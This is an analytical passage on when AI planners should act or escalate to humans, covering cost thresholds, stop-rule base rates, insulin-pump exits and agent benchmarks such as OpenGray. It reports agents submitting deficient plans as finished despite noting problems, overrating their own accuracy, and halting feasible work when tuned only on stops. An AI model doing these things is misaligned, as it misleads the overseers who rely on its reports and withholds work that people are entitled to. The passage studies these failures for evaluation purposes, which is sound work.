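In an earlier example, a planner kept trying while its next attempt had a better than one in 12 chance of success. Once it has a finished answer, it needs a different threshold to decide whether to act on that answer or ask a person. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *E* the cost of an escalation and *W* the cost of acting on a wrong answer. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average and escalating always costs *E*, so the planner should escalate when

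$$(1-p)\,W > E, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < 1-\frac{E}{W}$$

If an error is 20 times as bad as an escalation, the confidence threshold for acting is 95%. Acting on an answer that is 90% likely to be right is, on average, as bad as two escalations.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the planner's estimate of *p* is accurate, and show that any constant bias in the estimate raises that cost. With a threshold of 95%, a planner that overrates its chances by five percentage points acts on answers that may be only 90% likely to be right. One that underrates them by five points acts only when certain to be right, so it escalates almost everything.

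The formula assumes that the person is always right. If the person is right with probability *h*, the threshold becomes *h* − *E*/*W*. With *h* at 98%, the threshold drops from 95% to 93%. If the person is no more likely to be right than the planner, escalating is never worthwhile (premise 4).

For a radiotherapy planner, the threshold applies mainly to things that the dose calculation takes for granted, such as whether the outlines are correct.

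### Uncertain costs and permanent errors

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that costs are known and fixed, but acknowledge that real costs may be uncertain or depend on the situation. A rough range can still settle many cases. If an error is 5 to 50 times as bad as an escalation, the confidence threshold for acting lies between 80% and 98%. The planner should escalate any answer with confidence below 80% and can act on any answer above 98%, so the exact ratio matters only for answers in between.

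If an error is equally likely to be as bad as 5 escalations or as bad as 50, it is as bad as 27.5 on average, and the threshold should be 96%. The midpoint of the two thresholds, 89%, is too low because the worse possibility dominates the average. Uncertainty about how bad an error would be is therefore usually a reason for more caution. A clinic that wanted to guard against the worst case would use 98%.

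The confidence threshold for acting without escalating is also higher when errors can't be undone. Suppose a wrong answer does as much harm as 100 escalations, but staff notice 90% of errors in time and can reverse each of those with as much effort as two escalations. The average error is then equivalent to 11.8 escalations, and the threshold is just under 92%. If the action is irreversible, noticing the error doesn't reduce the harm, and the threshold is 99%.

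A threshold that high is hard to apply, because it takes hundreds or thousands of past cases to tell a 98% reliable answer from a 99.5% reliable one. The lunar rover's executor avoided this problem by measuring the preconditions of an irreversible action instead of estimating the chance that they held. Waiting is also more valuable before such an action, since the planner can usually still act later. But halts can do permanent harm too. The patient whose ambulance waited 40 minutes behind a stationary taxi could not get that time back, so *E* has to include such harm.

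### Base rates

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests should be stopped, and that a stop rule catches 90% of them and wrongly halts 4% of the rest. It makes 45 correct halts and 38 false ones, and misses 5 failures. The rule makes the correct decision on almost 96% of all requests, but only 54% of its halts are correct, because the 4% applies to 950 requests and the 90% to only 50.

The value of the same rule depends heavily on how common failures are. The last column shows how bad an error must be, relative to an escalation, for the rule to be better than no rule. In the middle row, the rule prevents 45 errors and causes 83 escalations, so an error must be more than 83/45, or about 1.8, times as bad as an escalation.

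| Requests per 1,000 that should be stopped | Correct halts | Missed failures | False halts | Halts that are right | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 39.8 | 10% | 9.8 escalations |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 38 | 54% | 1.8 escalations |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 32 | 85% | 1.2 escalations |

A rule can therefore be worth having even if nine out of ten halts are false, as long as an error is worse than about ten escalations. The table also implies that if a planner improves and fewer requests fail, an unchanged stop rule will be wrong in a larger share of its halts. Staff may then conclude that the rule has got worse.

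Staff may also stop paying attention, as the Therac-25's operators did after months of nuisance pauses. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (2025), a review of alarms from glucose sensors, cites an anonymous survey in which about a quarter of the parents and caregivers of children with diabetes admitted not responding when alarms went off repeatedly. If staff dismissed a quarter of all halts unread, the rule that catches 45 of 50 failures would in effect catch about 34, and the number missed would rise from 5 to about 16. Some of the harm from false halts therefore comes later, as missed failures. Each halt is also a greater burden when many arrive together, as in the surge of requests from Waymo's taxis, so a fixed *E* can be far too low on such days.

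### Combining several checks

When a planner uses more than one check, its rates of false halts and missed failures depend on how it combines them. Suppose each check misses 10% of failures and wrongly halts 4% of good requests, and the checks err independently. If the planner halts when either of two checks fires, it misses only the failures that both checks miss, which is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. But it also halts every good request that either check flags, so false halts rise to 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%. Requiring both checks to fire reduces false halts but misses more failures. The table applies each arrangement to 1,000 requests, 50 of which should be stopped, and gives a weighted total in which each error counts as 20 escalations.

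| The planner halts if | Share of failures missed | Share of good requests halted | Missed failures | False halts | Total cost, in escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| its only check fires | 10% | 4% | 5 | 38 | 183 |
| either of two checks fires | 1% | 7.8% | 0.5 | 74.5 | 134 |
| both of two checks fire | 19% | 0.16% | 9.5 | 1.5 | 232 |
| at least two of three fire | 2.8% | 0.47% | 1.4 | 4.4 | 81 |

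With no stop rule, the 50 errors would be as bad as escalating all 1,000 requests to a person. Even the worst arrangement in the table is much better than that. Halting when two of three checks fire does best here because it reduces both kinds of error compared with a single check. Halting when either of two checks fires does better only if one error is worse than about 79 escalations, and a harmful dose of radiation might well be.

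Industrial safety engineers face the same choice. A chemical plant may have a protective system that shuts down a reactor when its pressure gets too high. Engineers call the shutdown of a healthy reactor a *spurious trip*, and they call a fault that would keep the system from shutting down a dangerous reactor a *dangerous failure*. They call the arrangements in the table one-out-of-two, two-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting. Restarting a plant after a spurious trip carries risks of its own. Two-out-of-three voting is popular partly because one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

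These figures all assume that the checks fail independently. A *common-cause failure* disables several checks at once, for example because the sensors share a power supply or the same technician calibrated them all wrongly. Engineers often describe it with a *beta factor*, the proportion of failures that affect every check. If each check misses 10% of failures, and 10% of those misses have a shared cause, all the checks miss the same 1% of failures. Halting when either of two checks fires then misses 1.8% of failures, instead of 1% with full independence. Halting when any of three checks fires misses 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and adding more similar checks can't bring the total below 1%.

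In radiotherapy planning, a wrong outline of the spinal cord is a likely cause of several checks missing the same error. The optimiser, the dose report and a second dose calculation would all use that outline, so all would pass the plan. Comparing the outline with the patient's earlier scans would add more protection than a third dose calculation.

Language models that check one another may also have much in common. The two models in Shaikh's experiment both failed on 43 programming tasks, but would have both failed on about 18 if their errors had been independent. Some tasks are harder for all models, which is one shared cause of failure.

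### The thresholds that language models already have

A language model given no threshold for escalation still acts on some answers and escalates others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the implicit thresholds of eight models. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a hotel guest cancelled a booking, whether readers judged a comment toxic, and which of two films someone preferred. After each prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

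Most prompts included a statement of how reliable a simple rule was in similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared cases with different levels of reliability to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. Models with higher thresholds are more cautious. The last column below, calculated from the formula, shows how bad an error would have to be for that threshold to be right.

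| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost it would suit, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

Thresholds above 100% come from fitting a straight line to noisy data. According to that line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its answers were always right. Size doesn't predict caution, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than GPT-5-nano.

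None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts gave no relative weights for errors and escalations. But if an error were 20 times as bad as an escalation, six of the eight models would act too readily and the other two would escalate too often. If a hospital let the model decide when to escalate, replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower the hospital's threshold from 91% to 53% without anyone choosing that change.

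The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate when the prompt did not mention reliability. This self-estimate was too high in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages can hide errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low for some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high for some comments.

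If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Telling models how bad errors are relative to escalations helped some more than others. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating in 62% of cases without this information and 64% with it. Longer reasoning alone made no difference either, but the two changes together raised its accuracy to 79%. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 76% when given the information, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer.

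Training had a larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the reliability figure from the prompt, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, for six cost ratios and on the film task, which it had not seen in training.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt included the reliability figure. When the researchers removed it, the model made one up, typically between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly. Its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error was weighted as heavily as four escalations. The training taught the model to apply the threshold but not to estimate its own reliability. A short program can do the arithmetic just as well, so a planner's designers would gain more from better estimates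 of *p*.

### Asking too much and asking too little

Some planners can ask a question and carry on, rather than finishing alone or handing over the whole case. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this on 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries. People removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each task. One query, for example, is for the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Others contain contradictions or phrases with several reasonable meanings.

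The agent can put questions to a simulated person, in fact a language model with a list of the missing information. It answers a question that targets a gap on the list and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. *Precision* is the share of questions that target a gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps that the agent resolves. Low precision resembles a high rate of false halts, and low recall a high rate of missed failures. The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines them:

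$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

This average stays close to the lower of the two numbers. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores only 14.5%.

The table below counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
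|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | queries | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | queries | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | queries | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | queries | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
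| GPT-5.4 | software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. Part of the collapse occurs because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task, so it can ask fairly well about each gap and still fail most tasks. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps in a query, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would do so at least once on 36% of tasks, close to the 39% it actually solved.

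Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which fits poorly with premise 5. On a task with four gaps, an agent that asks two good questions and ignores the other two gaps scores 67% and fails the task. An agent that asks ten questions, four of which resolve all the gaps, scores only 57%, although it has everything it needs to succeed. For a radiotherapy planner, avoiding a deficient plan would be worth six unnecessary questions. The benchmark may also undercount useful questions, since it treats a question about a real uncertainty as irrelevant if that uncertainty isn't on its list.

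The two GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and continued with wrong assumptions, while Claude Opus 4.6 often did detect it. In 45% of the failures that a language-model judge classified as alignment failures, Claude stated in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A program that halted the run when such a statement appeared might catch many of Claude's failures, but it would do little for the GPT models, which need a check that doesn't depend on the model reporting a problem.

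Most of the gaps also became visible only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the query tasks but not explore the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Checks before the first attempt are still worthwhile because they take little time, but they would miss most of the problems in tasks like these.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Precision, recall and the number of tasks solved all improved on held-out tasks. Training on query tasks also improved results on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about when to ask. The evidence is limited to 30 held-out tasks of each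 kind.

The two numbers in the reward imply a threshold for asking. Counting only the points for each question, asking raises the expected reward when 0.3*q* is greater than 0.1(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that the question is relevant. The model should ask whenever *q* is above 25%. Designers who consider missed failures much worse than pointless questions could lower this threshold by reducing the penalty for irrelevant questions.

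### Insulin pumps that hand control back

The MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump that many people wore day and night, had a stop rule. Medtronic's pump, approved in the United States in 2016, was the first commercial pump to adjust insulin automatically using readings from a glucose sensor on the body. According to Medtronic's *About Auto Mode*, the pump controls the background supply of insulin, aiming for a glucose level of 120 mg/dL, while the wearer enters the carbohydrates in each meal and calibrates the sensor at least every 12 hours. When the pump leaves automatic mode, it returns control to the wearer, who may be at work, at school or asleep.

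Ozer, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G*, compared two kinds of insulin in 37 adults, who used each for seven weeks. Their insulin pumps left automatic mode 1,194 times in total.

| Reason for leaving automatic mode | Exits |
|---|---|
| Glucose above 300 mg/dL for one hour or above 250 for three | 359 |
| Automatic delivery at its upper limit for four hours, then 1.5 hours at a safe fallback rate | 194 |
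| Automatic delivery at its lower limit for 2.5 hours, then 1.5 hours at the fallback rate | 144 |
| The wearer turned automatic mode off | 171 |
| The wearer suspended the pump | 9 |
| Unidentified | 317 |

The two delivery limits caused 28% of the exits, and they work much like a stall rule. If a pump has delivered insulin at its allowed maximum for four hours and still calls for more, the tube that carries insulin under the skin may be blocked. Or the sensor may be reading too high, in which case more insulin would be dangerous. But a large meal can produce the same pattern without any fault. Ozer and colleagues recorded the reason for each exit but not whether the exit was necessary, so nobody can calculate a rate of false halts from these figures.

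Exits from automatic mode were more frequent in children. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* (Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues, 2019) followed 105 children aged 7 to 13 for three months. They averaged 5.8 exits per child per week, most of them caused by prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check or a missed calibration. No child had severe low blood glucose or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin. The share of time with glucose in the usual target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 56% before the children used automatic mode to 65% afterwards.

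That improvement complicates premise 5. If automatic mode controls glucose better than the wearer does, an unnecessary exit harms the wearer's health as well as taking up time. Too many exits could also lead people to give up automatic mode and lose its benefits every day.

*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) reports that 26 of 79 users (33%) had stopped using automatic mode after a year. In a conference abstract, Berget reported 49% among young people. These figures don't show how many people stopped because of the system's exits from automatic mode. In the study by Lal and colleagues, 16 of the 26 blamed sensor problems, and exits were not among the listed reasons. The categories overlap, though, since sensor faults and missed calibrations also cause exits. The review *Closed-loop systems* lists sensor error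 alerts, the work of calibration and excessive alarms among the main reasons for stopping.

Medtronic designed the pump's successor, the MiniMed 780G, to leave automatic mode less often. It also gives extra doses of insulin automatically, as often as every five minutes, to correct high glucose. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022) tested the new algorithm for about three months in 157 people aged 14 to 75. Participants spent 95% of the time in automatic mode and had 1.2 exits a week. The most common reasons were the wearer turning the mode off (0.3 a week), a missed calibration (0.3) and an expired sensor (0.2).

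That leaves about 0.4 exits a week for everything else, including high glucose and the delivery limits. In Ozer and colleagues' study, the delivery limits alone caused between 0.7 and 0.9 exits a week, depending on whether the count includes the first two weeks with each insulin. The participants were different, so this comparison is rough, but results from everyday use of the 780G are similar. *MiniMed 780G™ advanced hybrid closed-loop system performance in Egyptian patients* reports one exit a week, and the pump itself started fewer than half of them. In *Glycemic Control, Basal/Bolus Distribution, BMI and Meal Management in Children and Adolescents*, none of 83 young users stopped using the system during about six months of follow-up.

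Fewer exits could have meant more missed failures, such as a pump that kept adding insulin because of a faulty sensor. Carlson and colleagues found no severe low blood glucose and no ketoacidosis while participants used the new algorithm. That is reassuring about common problems, but the trial covered only about 39 person-years, so a serious event that happened on average once in 50 person-years would have had a 46% chance of not appearing.

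The best comparison is *A comparison of two hybrid closed-loop systems in adolescents and young adults* (FLAIR Study Group, 2021), because the same people used both systems. In random order, 113 people aged 14 to 29 used the 670G for 12 weeks and the new algorithm for 12 weeks. Their daytime glucose was above 180 mg/dL 37% of the time with the 670G and 34% with the new system. Their glucose was below 54 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, 0.50% of the time with the 670G and 0.46% with the new system. Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose with the 670G, and one person had one with the new system, though the researchers judged the episode unrelated to the system. NIDDK, the US government institute that funded the trial, reports that users were more satisfied with the new system.

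The 670G's frequent exits therefore don't seem to have made it measurably safer than a system that stayed in control for longer. This doesn't show that looser limits alone are safe, because the new algorithm also corrected high glucose better and so may have reached its limits less often. Carlson and colleagues do not report how the time limits changed. A trial could test the effect of the limits alone by giving the same algorithm short limits for some weeks and long ones for others, and having the wearer check the tube and take a finger-prick reading at every exit. Those checks would also show, for the first time, how many of the exits were false halts.

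## Testing stop decisions on tasks with known answers

As with the 670G's exits, nobody can tell from the doses alone whether the planner of a deficient radiotherapy plan should have stopped. On two kinds of task in OpenGray, a language-model agent submitted 27 plans that missed a core constraint, each with a list of its unmet goals. In 15 cases the request was impossible, so the agent should have stopped. In the other 12, the agent failed to find a plan that met every core constraint, though one existed. Nusrat and Thind could tell these cases apart only because they had beforehand proved each impossible request impossible and stored a plan for each achievable one.

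### Why tests need both kinds of request

A test of stop decisions needs both achievable and impossible tasks. Otherwise, a planner could get full marks by always halting or by never halting. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two versions of a task differ by one change. For example, an agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a policy, but in the altered task the official registry lists the version as 2025, so the agent should stop and ask. A model earns credit for a pair only if it completes the unaltered version and declines the altered one.

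A model that ignores the change and acts with probability *p* on every task gets both right with probability

$$p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4% with a different balance of errors. Gemini completed 90.5% of the sound tasks and declined 65.4% of the altered ones, while Claude completed 76.5% and declined 79.0%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the sound tasks and declined 59.1% of the altered ones. The gap between these two rates was widest for conflicting constraints, the kind of problem closest to an infeasible plan, where models completed 90% of the sound tasks and declined only 41% of the altered ones.

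Older models failed to stop even more often. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families on 40 solvable planning problems and 10 unsolvable ones. Most of the unsolvable problems were small variations on solvable ones, such as a delivery task without the only truck in the destination city. The models recognised an unsolvable problem in 32 of 360 runs (8.9%) and wrongly declared a solvable one impossible in 1 of 1,440. A test with only solvable problems would therefore have shown almost no errors in their stop decisions. These models were not trained to reason at length, so the 8.9% may be a poor guide to current ones.

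Scoring a planner only on impossible tasks during development can also make it worse at feasible ones. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, used an automatic search to rewrite the instructions and control software around GPT-5.5, keeping whichever version scored best. When the score counted only correct stops on impossible customer-service tasks, it rose from 42.2% to 60.9% on the tasks used for the search. On 32 new impossible tasks it stayed at 25%, and the share of new feasible tasks that the agent completed fell from 59.4% to 28.1%.

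A separate search rewarded both correct stops and completed tasks. On new tasks, its agent completed 59.4% of the feasible ones and stopped correctly on 31.3% of the impossible ones. With one run per task, the difference between correct-stop rates of 25% and 31.3% is two tasks, so the main benefit was avoiding the loss of completed feasible tasks. A clinic that adjusted its stop rule using only cases that should be stopped would risk the same kind of loss.

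### The design of OpenGray

Nusrat and Thind released OpenGray in October 2026. They built it from 100 public head-and-neck cases, using 10 to develop the planning systems, 30 to test them and 60 only to calibrate a measure of plan quality. The data include the matrix that converts beam intensities into dose, so anyone can recompute the dose of a submitted plan.

Each test patient has up to six tasks.

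| Task | What the request contains | Basis for the known answer | Correct decision | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine planning | the usual goals | none | submit | 30 |
| Conflicting note | a physician's note that contradicts a formal goal | the formal goal takes priority | flag the note, then submit or escalate | 30 |
| Missing structure | a core constraint on the left optic nerve, which is not outlined | the list of structures | escalate | 30 |
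| Coverage contradiction | target D99 of at least 78 or 78.5 Gy, but a whole-body maximum of 77 Gy | comparison of the two goals | escalate | 29 |
| Overlap contradiction | a high target dose and a low limit on the lower jaw, in shared tissue | count of shared voxels | escalate | 10 |
| Feasible control | usually a tightened spinal cord limit | a stored plan that meets every core constraint | submit | 25 |

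The main score, *decision accuracy*, covers only the last four tasks. Not every patient has all four, because the researchers left out any request whose answer they could not verify. For 20 of the 30 patients, for example, they could not construct an overlap contradiction that they could prove from the voxel count.

To make a feasible control, the researchers first searched for a plan with an unusually low dose to the spinal cord, using at most three optimisations. They stored this plan and set the new limit halfway between its cord dose and the usual 45 Gy. If the stored plan gave the cord 30 Gy, the new limit would be 37.5 Gy, so the planner could exceed the stored dose by up to 7.5 Gy and still meet the limit. A separate calculation confirmed every proof and recomputed the dose of every stored plan.

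Four systems attempted the tasks:

- The *script* sets objectives and adjusts their priorities by fixed rules, without a language model.
- The *checked script* first runs handwritten checks for missing structures and both kinds of contradiction.
- The *reviewed script* has a language model read the request once, then either escalate it or pass it to the script.
- The *full agent* has a language model choose every planning step.

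Each system had three optimisations per task and up to 15 planning actions, such as setting objectives, reading doses, submitting a plan or escalating. The voxel count could be worked out from the case summary, which gave the size of each structure and the fraction that overlapped each target. The two systems with a language model attempted each task twice with Terra, a large commercial model from OpenAI, and twice with Ministral 3 8B, a small open model that ran on a desktop computer.

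### Which conflicts the planners recognised

The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in the correct decision. The combined figure first averages each patient's tasks, then averages the patients.

| Task | Script | Checked script | Reviewed script, Terra | Full agent, Terra | Reviewed script, Ministral | Full agent, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing structure | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
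| Coverage contradiction | 0 | 100 | 100 | 96.6 | 22.4 | 13.8 |
| Overlap contradiction | 0 | 90 | 50 | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| Feasible control | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 64 |
| Decision accuracy | 60.0 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 92.1 | 31.7 | 43.5 |

Terra handled problems that were visible in the request. It escalated every missing structure and nearly every coverage contradiction, and it handled the physician's conflicting note correctly in 119 of 120 attempts. It escalated overlap contradictions, which required a calculation, less often. The reviewed script escalated them in 10 of 20 attempts and the full agent in 5 of 20. The 95% intervals are wide (25–75% and 10–40%) because there were only ten patients.

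The same request could also get a different decision on a second attempt. The full agent escalated five times, each time for a different patient, and submitted a plan on its other attempt for each of those patients. A bigger conflict did not guarantee a correct decision either. In the clearest case, the shared voxels exceeded the permitted exceptions by 550, yet each of the two systems missed the conflict once.

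Results from the development patients would have been misleading. With the full case summary, the reviewed script escalated all 25 attempts at overlap contradictions in five of those patients, but only half of the attempts in the test patients.

The handwritten checks caught nine of the ten overlap contradictions. They missed the smallest, which exceeded the permitted exceptions by two voxels, because the check allowed a two-voxel margin for rounding. Their 99.2% accuracy shows what a planner can achieve when its designers know which conflicts to expect.

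Many of Ministral's failures were technical. Its reply did not follow the required format in 113 of the reviewed script's 188 attempts, and the full agent failed in 26 attempts because the software could not read its planning actions. A physicist could also learn little from Ministral's escalations. The full agent escalated 20% of the impossible overlap requests and 14% of the feasible controls, and the reviewed script escalated 30% and 16%. None of the reviewed script's explanations for its overlap escalations mentioned the jaw. Without the feasible controls, these escalations could have been mistaken for a weak ability to detect conflicts.

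### How the combined score concealed missed conflicts

The overlap task makes up only 9.2% of decision accuracy, because few patients have one. Missing structures make up 34.2%, coverage contradictions 30.8% and feasible controls 25.8%. For the reviewed script with Terra, the calculation is

$$0.342\times100+0.308\times100+0.092\times50+0.258\times100\approx95.4$$

Missing half of the overlap contradictions therefore lowered its score by less than five points, and missing them all would still have left it above 90%. If each kind of task counts equally, the reviewed script scores 87.5% and the full agent 80.4%.

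The script scored 60% even though it missed every contradiction. It escalated when a structure was missing only because the software rejected an objective for a structure that did not exist. When the researchers required the stated reason to match the problem, its score fell to 25.8%. Under the original scoring, a planner that escalated everything would score 74.2%, well ahead of the script and of both systems that used Ministral.

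Scoring by pairs removes that advantage. Each pair has an overlap contradiction and a feasible control for the same patient, and a system must decide correctly on both, so the score reflects its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. A planner that escalated everything would get no pairs right. Seven patients have both kinds of request, which gives 14 pairs of attempts for each system with a language model. With Terra, the reviewed script got 7 of the 14 pairs right and the full agent got 3. Seven patients are too few for a precise comparison.

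### Whether a plan with its unmet goals listed is an escalation

The perfect scores on the feasible controls are misleading in a different way, because they include the 24% of plans that missed a core constraint. Some of these plans were far from acceptable, including one from the full agent with a D99 of 56.75 Gy in the main target. The goal was 66.5 Gy, and the stored plan exceeded that goal by almost 3 Gy. Nusrat and Thind calculated that counting a submission only when the plan met every core constraint would lower each system's score by 6.4 points.

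The script's starting priorities probably explain much of its difficulty. Every objective starts at a priority of 1. Three optimisations allow only two rounds of increases, which can double a target goal's priority to 4 and triple an organ goal's to 9. The search for the stored plans started core constraints at 1,000 and soft goals at 1. Longer optimisation could not correct the script's choice of objectives, and the researchers did not repeat that test with the full agent.

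There is a reasonable case for treating these submissions as escalations. The language models had instructions to escalate a request as infeasible only after demonstrating a conflict, and otherwise to plan within the budget and report any unmet goals. They followed these instructions on the feasible controls. Calling those requests infeasible would have been false and could have led a physician to relax the spinal cord limit unnecessarily. The physician also received a plan to work from and a list of its problems.

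But the planner submitted these plans with the same action it used for finished ones. If a physicist receives 50 submissions and 12 are deficient, only the attached notes distinguish them, and a busy physicist may miss a note. The physicist also can't tell from the notes whether the request was too strict or the search was poor. Other benchmarks separate identifying a problem from acting on it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an agent that voiced doubts but carried out the task anyway got no credit for declining it. Chen and colleagues found that an agent identified the obstacle in 84.4% of impossible computing tasks, but met their full standard for stopping in only 40.6%. That standard also required the agent to take the specified stop action, give the right reason and not invent a result.

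Submitting a plan with a note works as an escalation if the software holds every plan with an unmet core constraint until a physician decides. In a clinic without such a hold, the plan can go forward for treatment even if nobody reads the note, so the 24% are missed failures. OpenGray ends when the planner submits and does not simulate approval, so its results don't show which case applies.

The scoring also gives no credit to a planner that fails three times on a feasible control and asks for help, even if it could never have found the stored plan within its budget. Under the definition of a false halt used here, halting in that case would be correct. A fairer test would let the planner escalate a request as *unsolved* without claiming that it is impossible.

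| What the planner does | Request is feasible | Request is infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Submits an acceptable plan | correct | cannot happen |
| Submits a deficient plan as finished | missed failure | missed failure |
| Escalates as infeasible | wrong reason, even if the halt was right | correct |
| Escalates as unsolved | correct if it would have failed within its budget; otherwise a false halt | correct, but less informative |

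Testers can score the last row by recording the halt and then letting the planner use the rest of its budget. The full agent with Terra did worse by this standard than one would expect from its 92.1%. It ended 32 of its 70 attempts at the overlap contradictions and feasible controls without an acceptable plan, and it escalated 5 of those 32.

Tests should also count a correct stop whichever part of the planner triggers it. Chen and colleagues tried a version in which the surrounding software, not the language model, recorded the decision to stop. The software did so on 53 of 64 impossible tasks, but their measure did not count these stops because they wanted to know what the model could recognise. For a clinic, a stop triggered by reliable software is just as useful as one triggered by the model.

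### Requests just inside the boundary

Nusrat and Thind acknowledge that OpenGray covers only one set of head-and-neck cases, two kinds of contradiction and two language models. It also leaves out machine limits, and none of the 540 submitted plans met the limit on beam complexity that applied to the dataset's reference plans.

OpenGray's most important gap for testing a stop rule is that it has no versions of the contradictory requests with limits loosened just enough to be achievable. In every overlap contradiction, the limit on the jaw was between 47.7 and 59.7 Gy, while every feasible control kept the usual 73.5 Gy. A planner that escalated whenever the jaw's limit was below 60 Gy would therefore make the correct decision on all 35 of these requests without counting any voxels. There is no sign that any tested system did this, but a developer could easily tune a planner to the public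 tasks by accident. The researchers plan to keep some kinds of conflict secret in future versions.

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested reasoning with pairs of closely matched logical formulas. A formula sets conditions on variables that can be true or false, and it is satisfiable if some choice of values meets every condition. For example, the conditions "A or B", "A or not B" and "B or not A" all hold if A and B are both true. Adding "not A or not B" makes the formula unsatisfiable. Some language models scored high on ordinary measures by calling nearly every formula satisfiable. Zhang and colleagues exposed this by giving credit only when a model was right about both formulas in a pair.

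A matched pair for OpenGray would use the same patient and the same target goal with two different limits on the jaw. The researchers would have to prove that one limit was impossible and store a plan that met the other. There could be a wide gap between the highest limit that the voxel count rules out and the lowest that a stored plan meets, because the count ignores how beams travel through the body. Nobody would know whether the limits in that gap could be met. A proof that included the beams would narrow the gap, but Gorissen's experiments suggest that it could take many hours of computing near the boundary between possible and impossible limits.

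### Removing the tools a task needs

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created infeasible tasks automatically with a method called FeasiGen. They started with tasks that an agent completes by calling a fixed set of software tools, such as one for making payments. Three language models attempted each task. For each task that all three completed, the researchers removed the tools that every successful run had used. This turned 1,036 of 2,327 tasks into supposedly impossible ones.

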